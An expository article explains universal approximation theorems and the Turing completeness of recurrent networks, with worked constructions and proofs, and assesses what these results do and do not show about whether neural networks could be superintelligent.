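# Universal approximation and Turing completeness of neural networks, and what they imply about superintelligence

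## The question and the ideas it needs

A neural network is a mathematical function built from many simple, adjustable parts. Since the late 1980s, mathematicians have proved that several classes of networks are universal, meaning that for any function of some very broad kind, some network in the class computes it or approximates it as closely as desired. Universal approximation theorems show this for continuous functions (those whose output changes only slightly when the input changes slightly) on a closed, bounded region of inputs. Turing-completeness theorems show that networks with unlimited steps and memory can compute anything a computer can.

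Some people use these theorems to draw a conclusion about superintelligence, an intellect far beyond the best human minds. They argue that intelligent behaviour is a function from everything a system has taken in so far to what it does or writes next. Because networks are universal, they conclude that some network is superintelligent.

Versions of the argument predate today's AI. In 1990 the philosophers Paul and Patricia Churchland wrote that, by Turing's results, a standard computer with the right program, enough memory and enough time "can compute any rule-governed input-output function". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* quotes the passage as a misreading of Turing. A recent version comes from Frost and Miotti's *RA x ControlAI video* (2025), an animated film about extinction risk from AI. Its narrator cites "fundamental principles of computation" to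 suggest that a large enough model should manage any intellectual task that humans can do, while the universal approximation theorem appears on screen. Commenters on the forum LessWrong objected that polynomials have the same approximation property, and that the theorem has no bearing on how well a trained system handles new cases. One of the film's producers later wrote that the objection seemed "broadly correct", but that the script's main author had disagreed.

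People mean quite different things by "some network is superintelligent", and how serious the objection is depends on which one they mean.

### What a neural network computes

The smallest part of a network is the unit. It takes in several numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products and a constant called the bias, and passes the sum through a fixed function, the activation function σ:

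output = σ(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

A common choice for σ is the ReLU, max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Suppose two ReLU units receive a number x, one with weight 1 and the other with weight −1, and a final unit adds their outputs. For x = −3 the two units give 0 and 3, and for x = 5 they give 5 and 0. The network computes the absolute value of x, whose graph has a corner at zero because of the activation function. Without an activation function, any stack of layers would be equivalent to a single weighted sum, and the graph would be a straight line.

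Larger networks arrange units in layers, and each layer takes the outputs of the one before as its inputs. Width is the number of units in a layer, and depth is the number of layers. A network with 100 inputs, two layers of 1,000 units and one output unit has about 1.1 million weights. Each setting of those weights gives one function, and the network's expressivity is the range of functions it can represent as the weights vary.

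A feedforward network takes a fixed number of inputs and passes numbers through its layers once, from input to output, so the amount of computation is also fixed. A recurrent network keeps a set of numbers, its state, and at every step uses the same weights to compute a new state from the old one and the next piece of input. It can therefore run for any number of steps.

Transformers, the networks behind current language models, combine features of both designs. A transformer processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In each layer, every position gathers information from other positions, in proportions that depend on their content, then passes the result through a small feedforward network. One pass through all the layers produces a probability for each possible next token. The system picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the network again. Each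 pass has a fixed depth, as in a feedforward network, but the loop can repeat for many steps, as in a recurrent one. In practice, the loop is limited by the context window, which is the maximum length of text the transformer can process at one step.

Training usually starts with random weights and adjusts them over many steps. Each step measures how far the network's outputs are from the desired ones on a batch of examples. Gradient descent then calculates whether raising or lowering each weight would reduce that error, and changes each weight slightly in that direction.

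### Turing machines and computable functions

Alan Turing described his machines in a 1936 paper to settle what step-by-step procedures can and cannot do. A Turing machine has an endless tape of squares, a head that scans one square at a time, and a finite number of states. Its program is a finite list of rules. Each rule covers one combination of state and scanned symbol and specifies which symbol to write, which way to move, and which state comes next.

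The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing Machines* describes a machine that uses six rules to add two numbers. A block of n + 1 ones on its tape stands for the number n, and a single 0 separates the two numbers.

| State | If the square holds 0 | If the square holds 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | no rule | write 0, move right, go to state 2 |
| 2 | write 1, move right, go to state 3 | write 1, move right, stay in state 2 |
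| 3 | write 0, move right, go to state 4 | write 1, move left, stay in state 3 |
| 4 | no rule | write 0, move right, halt |

To add 1 and 2, the machine starts at the left end of 110111. In state 1 it erases the first 1. In state 2 it moves right to the gap between the numbers and fills it with a 1, which leaves 011111 on the tape. In state 3 it returns to the left end of the block of ones, and in state 4 it erases one more 1. After eight steps the machine halts with 001111 on the tape, where the four ones stand for 3.

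The same six rules add numbers of any length. A feedforward network cannot do this because it has a fixed number of inputs, so a longer sum needs a different network. Much of the later argument about real AI systems depends on this difference.

A function is computable if some step-by-step procedure produces each of its values in finite time. Turing made this exact by requiring that some Turing machine compute the function. He set no limit on steps or tape, so that a function would not fail the test just because computing it takes too much time or paper. A computable function may therefore be impossible to compute in practice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that some computable functions may need more memory than all the atoms in the universe could provide.

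There are functions that no Turing machine can compute, even with unlimited time and memory. One example relies on numbering all Turing machines, which is possible because each is a finite list of rules. The function that gives 1 if the nth machine eventually halts and 0 if it runs forever has a definite value for every n, but no Turing machine computes it.

Turing also showed that a single machine can imitate any other. His universal machine has the coded rules of the other machine on one part of its tape, and a running record of that machine's tape, head position and state on another part. It compares the latest entry in the record with each rule until it finds the one that applies, writes out the next entry, and starts over. Its own rules stay the same whichever machine it imitates. A system is Turing-complete if it can compute every function that some Turing machine computes, on inputs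 of any length. To prove that a system is Turing-complete, mathematicians need only show that it can imitate one universal machine.

### The Church-Turing thesis

The Church-Turing thesis, named after Turing and the logician Alonzo Church, links Turing machines to the informal idea of a procedure. It holds that a Turing machine can carry out every effective method. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a method is effective if it consists of a finite number of exact instructions, produces its result after finitely many steps, can in principle be carried out by a person with pencil and paper, and requires no insight, intuition or ingenuity from that person.

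The Church–Turing thesis has no generally accepted proof, and Turing thought that every argument for it must ultimately rest on intuition. But the evidence for it is strong, because Church, Turing and several later logicians defined effective calculation in very different terms, and every definition picked out exactly the same functions.

The thesis concerns only what a person can achieve by rote. Whether a physical machine could go beyond Turing machines and whether human thought is a computation at all are separate questions, and both are still open. The second matters for the inference about superintelligence because the conditions for an effective method set aside insight and ingenuity, which most people would expect of a superior intellect. These qualities may well be computable too, but that needs its own argument. The philosopher Jack Copeland calls the mistake of inferring from the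 thesis that the mind is computational the Church-Turing fallacy. It is an easy mistake to make. The blog post *Did I Commit the Church-Turing Fallacy?* describes its author's astonishment at finding the fallacy in an encyclopedia entry under the author's own name.

### What counts as superintelligence

The usual definition comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who counts an intellect as superintelligent if it can "greatly outperform the best current human minds" in many very general cognitive domains. Bostrom concedes that this is vague. Wilks (2019) explains that the requirement of many domains matters because computers have long beaten people at single tasks such as arithmetic and chess. AI Myths' *Superintelligence is coming soon* notes that even a pocket calculator would count as superintelligent without this requirement.

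Bostrom defines superintelligence by performance, which leaves open whether the system is conscious or understands anything as a person does. His definition therefore suits an argument that treats intelligence as a function from inputs to outputs. A single system can be superintelligent by computing just one function, provided it is a good enough one. Universality is instead a property of a whole class of networks, and it covers an enormous number of functions, nearly all of them useless. Proving that the class is universal doesn't determine which of its networks anyone will end up with.

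### Four things "in principle" can mean

The proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, which gave AI its name, assumed that every feature of intelligence "can in principle be so precisely described" that a machine could simulate it. AI Myths calls the underlying premise, that human intelligence is fundamentally computation, debatable. Even people who accept the premise may mean any of four claims when they say that a network could in principle be superintelligent.

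The weakest is that *a suitable network exists* as a mathematical object, whether or not anyone could build it. For a system that reads and writes text of limited length, a table could list every possible prompt with the reply a superintelligence would give. This assumes only that such replies exist. The table is finite, so a computer could in principle store it, and so could a large enough network. One commenter on Frost and Miotti's film made much the same point against the theorem, saying that a plain lookup table can also approximate any function if given an astronomical amount of space.

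A stronger claim is that *a network of feasible size exists*. The table is far too large to support this claim. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁴ different prompts of twenty tokens, while the observable universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms. A network of practical size would have to exploit some regularity in the replies, and the universality of networks doesn't guarantee that such regularity exists.

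Even if a small enough network exists, training may not be able to find it with the data and computation that people can supply. Some small network outputs next week's winning lottery numbers, but no training procedure will find it, because nothing in the available data indicates which network it is. Even when the data are sufficient, gradient descent may settle on worse weights. Theorists call this question learnability, to distinguish it from expressivity. The two are easily confused in conversation. When Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, defended the idea of general intelligence in December 2025, he wrote that a general system is, "in the Turing Machine sense", capable of "learning anything computable given enough time and memory (and data)". Turing's results are about computing and do not support this claim about learning.

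The last claim is that *its behaviour holds beyond the training data*. A network might add numbers of up to five digits without error and make mistakes with six-digit numbers. Countless functions agree on any finite set of examples but differ elsewhere, so a perfect fit to the examples does not show which of them the network has learned. The case for superintelligence depends heavily on this claim, since the training data cannot contain worked answers to problems that no human has solved.

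Opinion divides roughly three ways on whether universality shows that networks could be superintelligent. Hassabis speaks for those who answer yes. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* reports an exchange in which he described both human brains and AI foundation models as "approximate Turing Machines". The LessWrong commenters think the theorems are irrelevant, because capability depends on how well a learning algorithm generalizes, which can't be inferred from universality. The computer scientist Peter Denning answers no. According to TechNews' *圖靈假設一開始就錯了？* (2026), he argues in the book *Turing's Mistake* that AI can never master tacit knowledge, the know-how that people have but cannot put into words.

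## Universal approximation: what wide or deep networks can represent

The best-known universality theorem concerns feedforward networks with one hidden layer, which is a layer of units between the inputs and the output. Given a list x of d input numbers, such a network computes

F(x) = a₁σ(w₁·x + b₁) + a₂σ(w₂·x + b₂) + … + aₘσ(wₘ·x + bₘ)

The width is m. Unit j has its own list of d weights wⱼ, a bias bⱼ and an output weight aⱼ, and wⱼ·x is its weighted sum of the inputs. The sharpest form of the theorem comes from Leshno, Lin and colleagues (1993), in *Multilayer Feedforward Networks With a Nonpolynomial Activation Function Can Approximate Any Function*:

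> Let σ be a continuous activation function and K a closed, bounded set of inputs, such as the cube of all x whose d coordinates lie between 0 and 1. If σ is not a polynomial, then for every continuous function f on K and every tolerance ε > 0, there are a width m and weights such that |F(x) − f(x)| ≤ ε at every x in K. If σ is a polynomial, then for some continuous function on the cube and some ε > 0, no width is enough.

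The activation function and the domain K are fixed first, followed by any continuous function f, however jagged, and any tolerance ε > 0, however small. The width m and the weights are chosen last, so they may depend on both f and ε. The network must stay within ε of f at every point of K, which is stricter than being close on average. The theorem gives no formula for m and no method for finding the weights, so it is only about what networks can represent.

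The theorem took four years to reach this form. Cybenko (1989), in *Approximation by Superpositions of a Sigmoidal Function*, proved it for continuous sigmoidal activations, which tend to 0 for large negative inputs and to 1 for large positive ones. Ken-ichi Funahashi, and Kurt Hornik with Maxwell Stinchcombe and Halbert White, proved closely related versions the same year. Mukherjee and Talukdar (2026), in their survey *Approximation Theory for Neural Networks*, note that the three proofs use quite different techniques. Hornik (1991) then showed that any continuous, bounded, non-constant activation works. That result excludes ReLU, which is unbounded, but the 1993 theorem covers it. The non-polynomial version is often misattributed. For example, Halverson (2026), in *Pre-Strings Lectures on Artificial Intelligence*, credits it to Cybenko.

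The polynomial half of the theorem holds because adding units to a single hidden layer cannot raise the degree of its output above that of the activation function. Polynomials can approximate any continuous function, but only if their degree is unlimited. If σ(z) = z², for example, each unit outputs a quadratic function of the inputs, and the sum of quadratics is still quadratic. On the interval from −1 to 1, every quadratic differs from x³ by at least 1/4 somewhere.

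### A proof for one input

For one input and ReLU units, the theorem can be proved by constructing the network. Let f be a continuous function on the interval from 0 to 1. Because the interval is closed and bounded, there is a distance δ such that f changes by at most ε between any two points no more than δ apart. We cut the interval into n equal pieces, each no longer than δ, with endpoints t₀ = 0, t₁, …, tₙ = 1. We then plot the value of f at each endpoint and join neighbouring points with straight lines.

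This zigzag stays within ε of f. At any x, its height is a weighted average of the values of f at the two ends of the piece. Both values are within ε of f(x), so their average is too.

A ReLU network can draw the zigzag exactly. Write s₁, …, sₙ for the slopes of the pieces from left to right:

F(x) = f(0) + s₁·ReLU(x − t₀) + (s₂ − s₁)·ReLU(x − t₁) + … + (sₙ − sₙ₋₁)·ReLU(x − tₙ₋₁)

Each unit outputs zero until x reaches that unit's endpoint, then rises with slope 1. Its output weight is the change in the zigzag's slope there. The construction needs n units, plus one with input weight 0 and bias 1 to supply the constant f(0).

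In the lecture notes *Universal Approximation*, Sutherland (2025) gives the same kind of proof for threshold units, which jump from 0 to 1, so the approximation is a staircase. *A visual proof that neural nets can compute any function*, from *Neural Networks and Deep Learning*, extends the idea to the S-shaped sigmoid. With weight w = 999 and bias b, a sigmoid unit is almost indistinguishable from a step at x = −b/w. Two such steps with opposite output weights make a bump, and a row of bumps of the right heights approximates the target function.

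For smooth activations there is a different route. Choose a bias b at which the second derivative σ″(b) is not zero. As h shrinks, the expression

[σ(b + hx) − 2σ(b) + σ(b − hx)] / (h²σ″(b))

comes as close as desired to x² on any bounded interval, and it is a network of only three units. Similar combinations give x³, x⁴ and every higher power. A suitable bias exists for each power because a smooth function whose kth derivative is zero everywhere is a polynomial. Sums of powers approximate every continuous function on the interval, so the networks do as well. The output weights grow like 1/h², however, so a small number of units can hide enormous weights.

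### The example of x²

Take f(x) = x² on the interval from 0 to 1 and cut it into n equal pieces. On the piece from t to t + 1/n, the straight line lies above the curve by exactly

(x − t)(t + 1/n − x)

This gap is largest halfway along, where both factors equal 1/(2n), so the error is at most 1/(4n²) on every piece. Five pieces therefore give an error of at most 1/100. Their slopes are 0.2, 0.6, 1, 1.4 and 1.8, and the network is

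F(x) = 0.2·ReLU(x) + 0.4·ReLU(x − 0.2) + 0.4·ReLU(x − 0.4) + 0.4·ReLU(x − 0.6) + 0.4·ReLU(x − 0.8)

At x = 0.5, only the first three units are active. They contribute 0.1, 0.12 and 0.04, which add up to 0.26. The true value is 0.25, so the error is 0.01, the most allowed. At x = 0.6, where two pieces meet, the network gives the true value, 0.36.

A staircase of equal steps, each starting at the height of the curve, needs 200 threshold units to reach the same tolerance. The theorem holds for both activations and provides no information about this difference. Four linear pieces, rather than five, are enough if the whole zigzag is lowered by half its maximum error. The lines are never below the curve, so this shift halves the error.

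No finite ReLU network can equal x² exactly, because the graph of its output consists of straight pieces. The theorem guarantees only that the error can be made arbitrarily small.

### From one input to many

The Stone–Weierstrass theorem extends the one-input result to any number of inputs. It applies to a family of continuous functions on a closed, bounded set. The family can approximate every continuous function on the set if it meets three conditions: sums, multiples and products of its members also belong to it; for any two points, some member takes different values at them; and at every point, some member is not zero.

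Sutherland applies this to weighted sums of exponentials e^(w·x). The product of e^(u·x) and e^(v·x) is e^((u+v)·x), so multiplying two such sums gives another, and the other conditions are easy to check. Some finite sum of exponentials is therefore within ε/2 of the target.

Each exponential depends on x only through the number w·x, which stays within a bounded interval for x in K. The one-input construction can therefore replace each exponential with a row of ReLU units. There are finitely many exponentials, so with enough units for each, the replacements add a total error of at most ε/2. The result is a ReLU network with one hidden layer that is within ε of the target everywhere on K.

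### Cybenko's proof and the mistake in it

Cybenko's proof is by contradiction and does not construct a network. Suppose that networks with one hidden layer could not approximate every continuous function on the cube. By the Hahn–Banach theorem, there would then be a rule that assigns a number to each continuous function, respects sums and multiples, and gives zero for every network but not for every function. By the Riesz representation theorem, any such rule amounts to distributing positive and negative charge over the cube, multiplying the function by the charge at each point, and adding up the results. So some distribution of charge, not zero everywhere, would give zero for every unit σ(w·x + b).

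The rest of the proof shows that no such charge exists. Multiplying w and b by an ever larger number sharpens a sigmoidal unit into a step, which is 1 on one side of a flat boundary and 0 on the other. The total charge on each side of every flat boundary must therefore be zero. A flat slice of the cube between two parallel boundaries is the difference between two such sides, so it also carries zero charge. Cybenko then extended this result from slices to the waves sin(w·x) and cos(w·x), against which the charge also adds up to zero. This means the charge's Fourier transform is zero, which is only possible if the charge is zero everywhere.

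Cybenko's mistake is in the passage from slices to waves, where he claimed that step functions with finitely many steps can approximate every bounded function on the whole number line. *A Note on Cybenko's Universal Approximation Theorem* (Wang, 2025) gives sin x as a counterexample, because a function with finitely many steps must be constant from some point on, while the sine keeps swinging between −1 and 1. Wang thought the gap might be impossible to repair with Cybenko's approach, and suspected that a non-zero charge could have a total of zero on each side of every flat boundary.

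The proof has a short repair. The charge lies on the cube, where w·x stays within a bounded interval. On such an interval, a staircase with enough narrow steps follows the sine and cosine as closely as desired. The charge therefore adds up to zero against every wave, so the last step of the proof is valid. This also shows that the charge Wang had in mind does not exist. Mukherjee and Talukdar repeat the original slip in their 2026 survey.

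Cybenko's universal approximation theorem does not depend on his proof. Hornik, Stinchcombe and White used the Stone–Weierstrass theorem to prove universal approximation in 1989, and later, more general results by Hornik and by Leshno and colleagues include Cybenko's as a special case.

### Narrow networks of unlimited depth

The theorems so far keep one hidden layer and let its width grow. Width and depth can also swap roles, as the x² example shows. Because x² curves upward throughout, its five-piece zigzag is at every point the highest of five straight lines:

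0.2x, 0.6x − 0.08, x − 0.24, 1.4x − 0.48, 1.8x − 0.8

A ReLU unit can compare two numbers, since max(u, v) = v + ReLU(u − v). A deep network can therefore start with the first line and compare the highest line so far with one more line at each layer. One unit per layer passes x along unchanged, and a second tracks the highest line so far. Four layers of two units compute exactly the same function as one layer of five.

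*Approximating Continuous Functions by ReLU Nets of Minimal Width* (Hanin and Sellke, 2017) generalised this device, alternating maximum and minimum to approximate any continuous function of d inputs with ReLU layers of width d + 1. *The Expressive Power of Neural Networks* (Lu, Pu and colleagues, 2017) instead measured closeness by the total error over the whole input space. *Universal Approximation with Deep Narrow Networks* (Kidger and Lyons, 2019) extended the result to nearly every activation function.

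| Result | Activation | Hidden layers | Sufficient width for d inputs and one output | Measure of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leshno and colleagues | any continuous non-polynomial | one | no upper limit | largest error on a closed, bounded set |
| Lu and colleagues | ReLU | no upper limit | d + 4 | total error over all of space |
| Hanin and Sellke | ReLU | no upper limit | d + 1 | largest error on a closed, bounded set |
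| Kidger and Lyons | nearly any that is not a straight line | no upper limit | d + 3 | largest error on a closed, bounded set |

Kidger and Lyons treat units as registers, the small stores where a processor keeps the numbers it is working on. In each layer, d units hold copies of the d inputs, one holds the running output, and one or two do the next piece of the calculation. A unit with a curved activation function can still copy a number, because any smooth curve is almost straight over a short enough stretch. The unit shrinks the number, passes it through that stretch and scales it back up.

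Polynomial activations, which fail in a single layer, work in deep networks. With σ(z) = z², two units can multiply x and y, because xy = [(x + y)² − (x − y)²]/4. Each further layer can raise the degree, so a deep network is not limited to quadratics.

### Why too narrow a network fails

Adding depth cannot always make up for a lack of width. In a ReLU network with one input and one unit per layer, each layer applies a function that either never decreases or never increases. Chaining such functions gives another of the same kind, so the network cannot reproduce (x − ½)² on the interval from 0 to 1, which falls and then rises, however many layers it has. Its smallest possible maximum error is 1/8, which it achieves by outputting 1/8 everywhere.

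Hanin and Sellke proved that width d is too small for every number of inputs d, using the same bowl-shaped function in more dimensions. With two inputs, the contour lines of the bowl are circles. A ReLU network of width 2 can't produce closed contours like these. In the region where every unit is active, the network computes a weighted sum of its inputs, so its contours are straight. Anywhere else, some unit outputs zero and its layer loses one of its two coordinates, so the input can move to infinity along some path without changing the output. Since no contour can form a ring around the bottom of the bowl, the error stays above a fixed amount at any depth. A third unit per layer removes this obstacle. Johnson (2018), in *Deep, Skinny Neural Networks are not Universal Approximators*, found similar limits for other activations.

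Ren and Lim (2026), in *Low-dimensional topology of deep neural networks*, give a more visual example. Two rings in three-dimensional space are linked like two links of a chain, and the network must tell which ring a point belongs to. Its last step is a weighted sum, so the earlier layers have to move the rings to opposite sides of a flat plane. With three units per layer and an activation that never changes direction, they can't:

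- An invertible layer of weights stretches, turns or reflects space, which leaves the rings linked.
- A layer of weights that is not invertible flattens space onto a plane, a line or a point, and the images of linked rings then collide.
- The activation shifts points along each axis without changing their order, so the rings never pass through each other on the way. They either stay linked or collide at the end.

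If a layer maps a point of one ring and a point of the other to the same place, no later layer can give them different outputs. Adding a fourth unit to each layer solves the problem, because linked rings can be separated in four dimensions.

Other designs avoid this limit without extra width. Ren and Lim show that an activation function that both rises and falls can fold space and so unlink the rings. Attention, the step in which a transformer's positions gather information from one another, can also do this, as can skip connections, which carry a layer's input around the layer and add it to the output. For example, a skip connection lets a ReLU unit compute |x| as x + 2·ReLU(−x), which folds the number line at zero. Hanin and Sellke had already noted that width 1 is enough if every layer also receives the original input and feeds the final output directly, because each unit of a wide layer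 can then become its own layer. Transformers have both attention and skip connections, so the minimum-width results for plain stacks of layers do not apply to them.

### What "infinitely wide" leaves out

Every network in these theorems is finite, but the theorems set no upper limit on its size. The statement that an infinitely wide or infinitely deep network can compute any function, often used to summarise them, is therefore loose. Finite decimals such as 3.14, 3.142 and 3.1416 approximate π in a similar way, since some finite decimal meets any tolerance but none equals π. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) makes the same point about the phrase "as m → ∞", which means only that a large enough m exists for each target and accuracy.

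No single width is enough for every target function. A network with one input and one hidden layer of 100 ReLU units has at most 101 straight pieces, so its output changes sign at most 101 times. The function sin(120πx) changes sign 119 times between 0 and 1. To keep its error below 1 everywhere on that interval, a network would have to match the sign of every peak and trough, which 100 units cannot do. Its largest error is therefore no smaller than that of a network that always outputs 0. A wider network can approximate this function closely, but not a sine wave of high enough frequency.

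Networks of truly infinite width do appear in theories of training, as a mathematical limit. The approximation theorems do not need them.

### Where the conditions matter

**Continuity.** A network with a continuous activation is continuous, so it cannot reproduce a sudden jump. If the target is 0 below x = ½ and 1 from there on, every such network is wrong by at least ½ at or near the jump. This restriction is mild in practice, because a steep ramp can match the target everywhere outside an arbitrarily narrow strip around ½. Cybenko used this kind of approximation for decision regions, where the output indicates whether a point belongs to a set.

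The theorem's continuity requirement does not rule out any function on prompts up to a given length. There are finitely many such prompts, a network can receive them as separate points, and a continuous function can take any desired values at finitely many separate points. Sutherland notes that some network therefore approximates the next bit of a very smart human's response to any text of up to 128,000 bytes, but that this network would be very large. The theorem thus supports the weakest claim about superintelligence, that a suitable network exists, for prompts up to a fixed length.

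The error tolerance ε must be fixed before the network is chosen, and a smaller ε may require a different, larger network. This hardly matters for yes-or-no answers, because rounding removes any error below ½. It matters more when a system feeds its output back in as input, since small errors can then grow from step to step. The measure of error also matters because, as Zhao points out, a network can be close to its target on average and still behave badly on rare inputs. Results that bound the largest error rule this out within K, but Lu and colleagues' result, which bounds the total error, does not.

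The theorem requires a closed, bounded domain, and the function 1/x shows why the domain must be closed. On the interval 0 < x ≤ 1, the function is continuous but grows without limit near 0. A network with a continuous activation stays bounded there, so its worst-case error is infinite. On the closed interval from 0.001 to 1, the theorem applies.

The function sin x shows why the domain must be bounded. Between −10 and 10, a ReLU network can approximate it to within 0.01 using a zigzag of 71 straight pieces of equal width. That network has no bends beyond 10, so its last piece continues as a straight line with a slope of about −0.9. At x = 20 the output is about −9.6, while sin x is 0.91. Adding units can move the last bend further out, but every finite network has a last bend. Beyond it, the output is either constant or a straight line that rises or falls without limit, so the error reaches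 at least 1.

Sigmoid units do no better, because they all flatten out far from zero and the output settles to a constant. A single unit with σ(z) = sin z would match this target exactly on the whole line, but finite sums of such units are bounded, so they cannot approximate the function x there. The theorem does not guarantee a good approximation outside K, where accuracy depends on whether the activation suits the target.

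The theorem also does not cover inputs of unlimited length, because it concerns feedforward networks. Handling them requires a network that can run for more steps on longer inputs.

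## Turing completeness: what recurrent networks can compute

A feedforward network of fixed size cannot be Turing-complete, because longer strings do not fit its inputs. Packing a string of any length into the digits of one input number solves this problem, but the network is then limited by its fixed number of steps. Suppose a ReLU network must decide whether a string of bits contains an odd number of 1s. Among strings of length n there are 2ⁿ⁻¹ pairs that differ only in the last bit, such as 0110 and 0111. The two strings in a pair are neighbours on the number line and have opposite answers, so the network's output has to cross ½ between them. Once the strings are long enough, the graph of the output has too few straight pieces to cross ½ that many times, as with the rapid sine wave in the previous section.

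A recurrent network can do this task with two ReLU units, reading the bits one at a time. If the units' current outputs are p and q and the next bit is u, their new outputs are ReLU(p + q − u) and ReLU(u − p − q). The sum p + q starts at 0, switches between 0 and 1 whenever u is 1, and otherwise stays the same. The same two units work for strings of any length.

Other tasks need more memory. To check that opening and closing brackets match, a machine must count the brackets still open, and that count can grow without limit. A Turing machine can write the count on its tape, but a recurrent network has only a fixed number of units. If each unit holds 0 or 1, N units have at most 2ᴺ joint states. The network is then a finite automaton, a machine with finitely many states and no tape, so it cannot match brackets nested to unlimited depth.

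### A tape in two numbers

*On The Computational Power Of Neural Nets* (Siegelmann and Sontag, 1992; journal version 1995) solved the memory problem by storing the whole tape in the digits of two numbers. The network's units use a clipped activation σ, which leaves numbers between 0 and 1 unchanged and turns negative numbers into 0 and numbers above 1 into 1.

They first replaced the tape with two stacks. A stack is a pile of symbols in which a machine can read or remove (pop) only the top symbol, or put another on top of it (push). One stack holds everything to the left of the Turing machine's head, with the nearest symbol on top. The other holds the scanned symbol and everything to its right. To move the head right, the machine pops a symbol from the right-hand stack and pushes it onto the left-hand one.

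A stack with the bits b₁, b₂, …, bₖ, from the top down, becomes the number

q = (2b₁ + 1)/4 + (2b₂ + 1)/4² + … + (2bₖ + 1)/4ᵏ

In base 4, each 0 on the stack becomes the digit 1 and each 1 becomes the digit 3. The stack 1, 0, 1 is therefore 3/4 + 1/16 + 3/64 = 55/64, and an empty stack is 0. Every stack operation is one weighted sum followed by clipping:

| Operation | Formula | Result for q = 55/64 |
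|---|---|---|
| Read the top bit b | σ(4q − 2) | σ(1.4375) = 1 |
| Test whether the stack holds anything | σ(4q) | σ(3.4375) = 1 |
| Pop the top bit b | σ(4q − 2b − 1) | 7/16, the stack 0, 1 |
| Push a new bit b | σ(q/4 + b/2 + 1/4) | for b = 0, 119/256, the stack 0, 1, 0, 1 |

With the digits 1 and 3, a stack with 0 on top lies between ¼ and ½, and a stack with 1 on top lies between ¾ and 1. Because of the gap between these ranges, a unit with a slope of 4 can always read the top bit. Ordinary binary leaves no such gap. The stack 0, 1, 1, 1 would become 7/16 and the stack 1 would become 8/16. Adding more 1s to the end of the first stack would bring its value as close to ½ as one likes, so a unit that reads the top bit would need an unlimited slope.

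The network must also pop a stack at some steps and leave it alone at others. If a control bit c is 1 for "pop" and 0 for "leave", the obvious formula multiplies c by the value of the stack, but these units can only add. J. B. Pollack, who had built a universal network with multiplying units in 1987, conjectured that multiplication was necessary. Siegelmann and Sontag avoided it with the expression

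σ(4q − 2b + 3c − 4) + σ(q − c)

When c is 1, the first term is the popped stack and the second is 0. When c is 0, the first term is 0 and the second is q.

Binary units store the Turing machine's state and select the rule that applies. They can do this because σ(a + b − 1) equals 1 only if the bits a and b are both 1. Each step of the Turing machine takes four updates of the network.

Therefore, for every computable function, some recurrent network with rational weights computes it on inputs of every length. If a Turing machine needs T steps, the network needs 4T updates plus some multiple of the input's length. Conversely, a Turing machine can simulate any such network, since it can do exact arithmetic with fractions, so the two compute the same functions.

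This result applies to prompts of any length, unlike the approximation theorem. If some computable function gives a superintelligent reply to text of any length, a single recurrent network computes that function.

The network can be surprisingly small. Siegelmann and Sontag estimated that 1,058 units are enough to imitate a universal Turing machine, and called the figure very conservative. Chung and Siegelmann (2021), in *Turing Completeness of Bounded-Precision Recurrent Neural Networks*, give a formula for a Turing machine with Q states and S symbols:

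number of units = 2S + ⌈log₂ Q⌉ + QS + 5

where ⌈log₂ Q⌉ is the number of bits needed to label the states. Their version takes three updates per step. The adding machine described earlier has two symbols and five states, counting the halted one, so it needs 22 units. It adds 1 and 2 in eight steps, which the network reproduces in 24 updates. A known universal machine with six states and four symbols needs only 40 units, although it may take on the order of T⁶ steps to imitate T steps of another machine.

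No algorithm can determine, for every such network, whether a given unit will ever output 0, because such an algorithm could be used to solve the halting problem, which Turing proved undecidable.

### The cost in precision and time

Each symbol on a stack takes up one base-4 digit, or two bits. The common single-precision format stores a number's digits in a 24-bit significand, so it can hold a stack of twelve symbols. If a program pushes a 1 onto a full stack, rounding destroys the symbol at the bottom. A 0 there disappears, while a 1 rounds up and corrupts the symbol above it. A tape of a million symbols needs about two million bits, split between two numbers.

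Chung and Siegelmann stress that this precision is unbounded rather than infinite. The network's numbers have finitely many digits at any moment, but any fixed limit on the number of digits is too low for some computation.

The proof also assumes unlimited time. *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling* (2023) explains that recurrent networks in practice perform a constant number of operations for each symbol they read or write. But Siegelmann and Sontag's network can keep running after its input has ended, for as long as the Turing machine would. *Formal Language Theory Meets Modern NLP* (2021) adds that people can construct the weights for such a network by hand, but gradient descent seems unlikely to find them easily.

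### How the result depends on its assumptions

Small changes to the assumptions greatly alter the result. In the table, polynomial time means the number of updates grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length.

| Numbers and memory | Time | What a network can compute |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed number of bits per unit | unlimited | what a finite automaton can |
| Rational weights, unbounded precision | unlimited | what a Turing machine can |
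| Arbitrary real weights, exact arithmetic | polynomial | the class P/poly, which includes some non-computable functions |
| Arbitrary real weights, exact arithmetic | exponential | every yes-or-no function of strings |
| Any weights, with random noise at every step | unlimited | at most what a finite automaton can |
| A fixed number of bits per unit, plus stacks that grow | unlimited | what a Turing machine can |

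A recurrent network with fixed precision is a finite automaton, because N units that each store p bits have at most 2ᵖᴺ joint states. According to *Distance and Equivalence between Finite State Machines and Recurrent Neural Networks* (2020), Korsky and a co-author proved that finite-precision recurrent ReLU networks and finite automata are computationally equivalent. Knowing that a network is a finite automaton tells us little about its practical ability, however. A laptop with a fixed amount of memory is also a finite automaton, and a network of a thousand 16-bit units can have up to 2¹⁶⁰⁰⁰ joint states.

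Noise has a similar effect even when the weights are exact. Maass and Orponen (1996), in *On the Effect of Analog Noise in Discrete-Time Analog Computations*, studied systems in which a random disturbance shifts the state after every step. They required only that the final answer be right with a probability above ½ by some fixed margin. Under mild conditions on the noise, such a system can recognise only what a finite automaton can, however weak the noise and however long the system runs. This is because noise turns each state into a probability distribution over possible states, and a bounded state space has room for only finitely many distributions that remain reliably distinguishable in later steps.

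In the stack encoding, changing the sixth symbol changes the stored number by 2/4⁶, or about 0.0005, so noise of 0.001 hides that symbol and everything below it. Popping the symbols above them does not recover them, because each pop multiplies the existing error by four.

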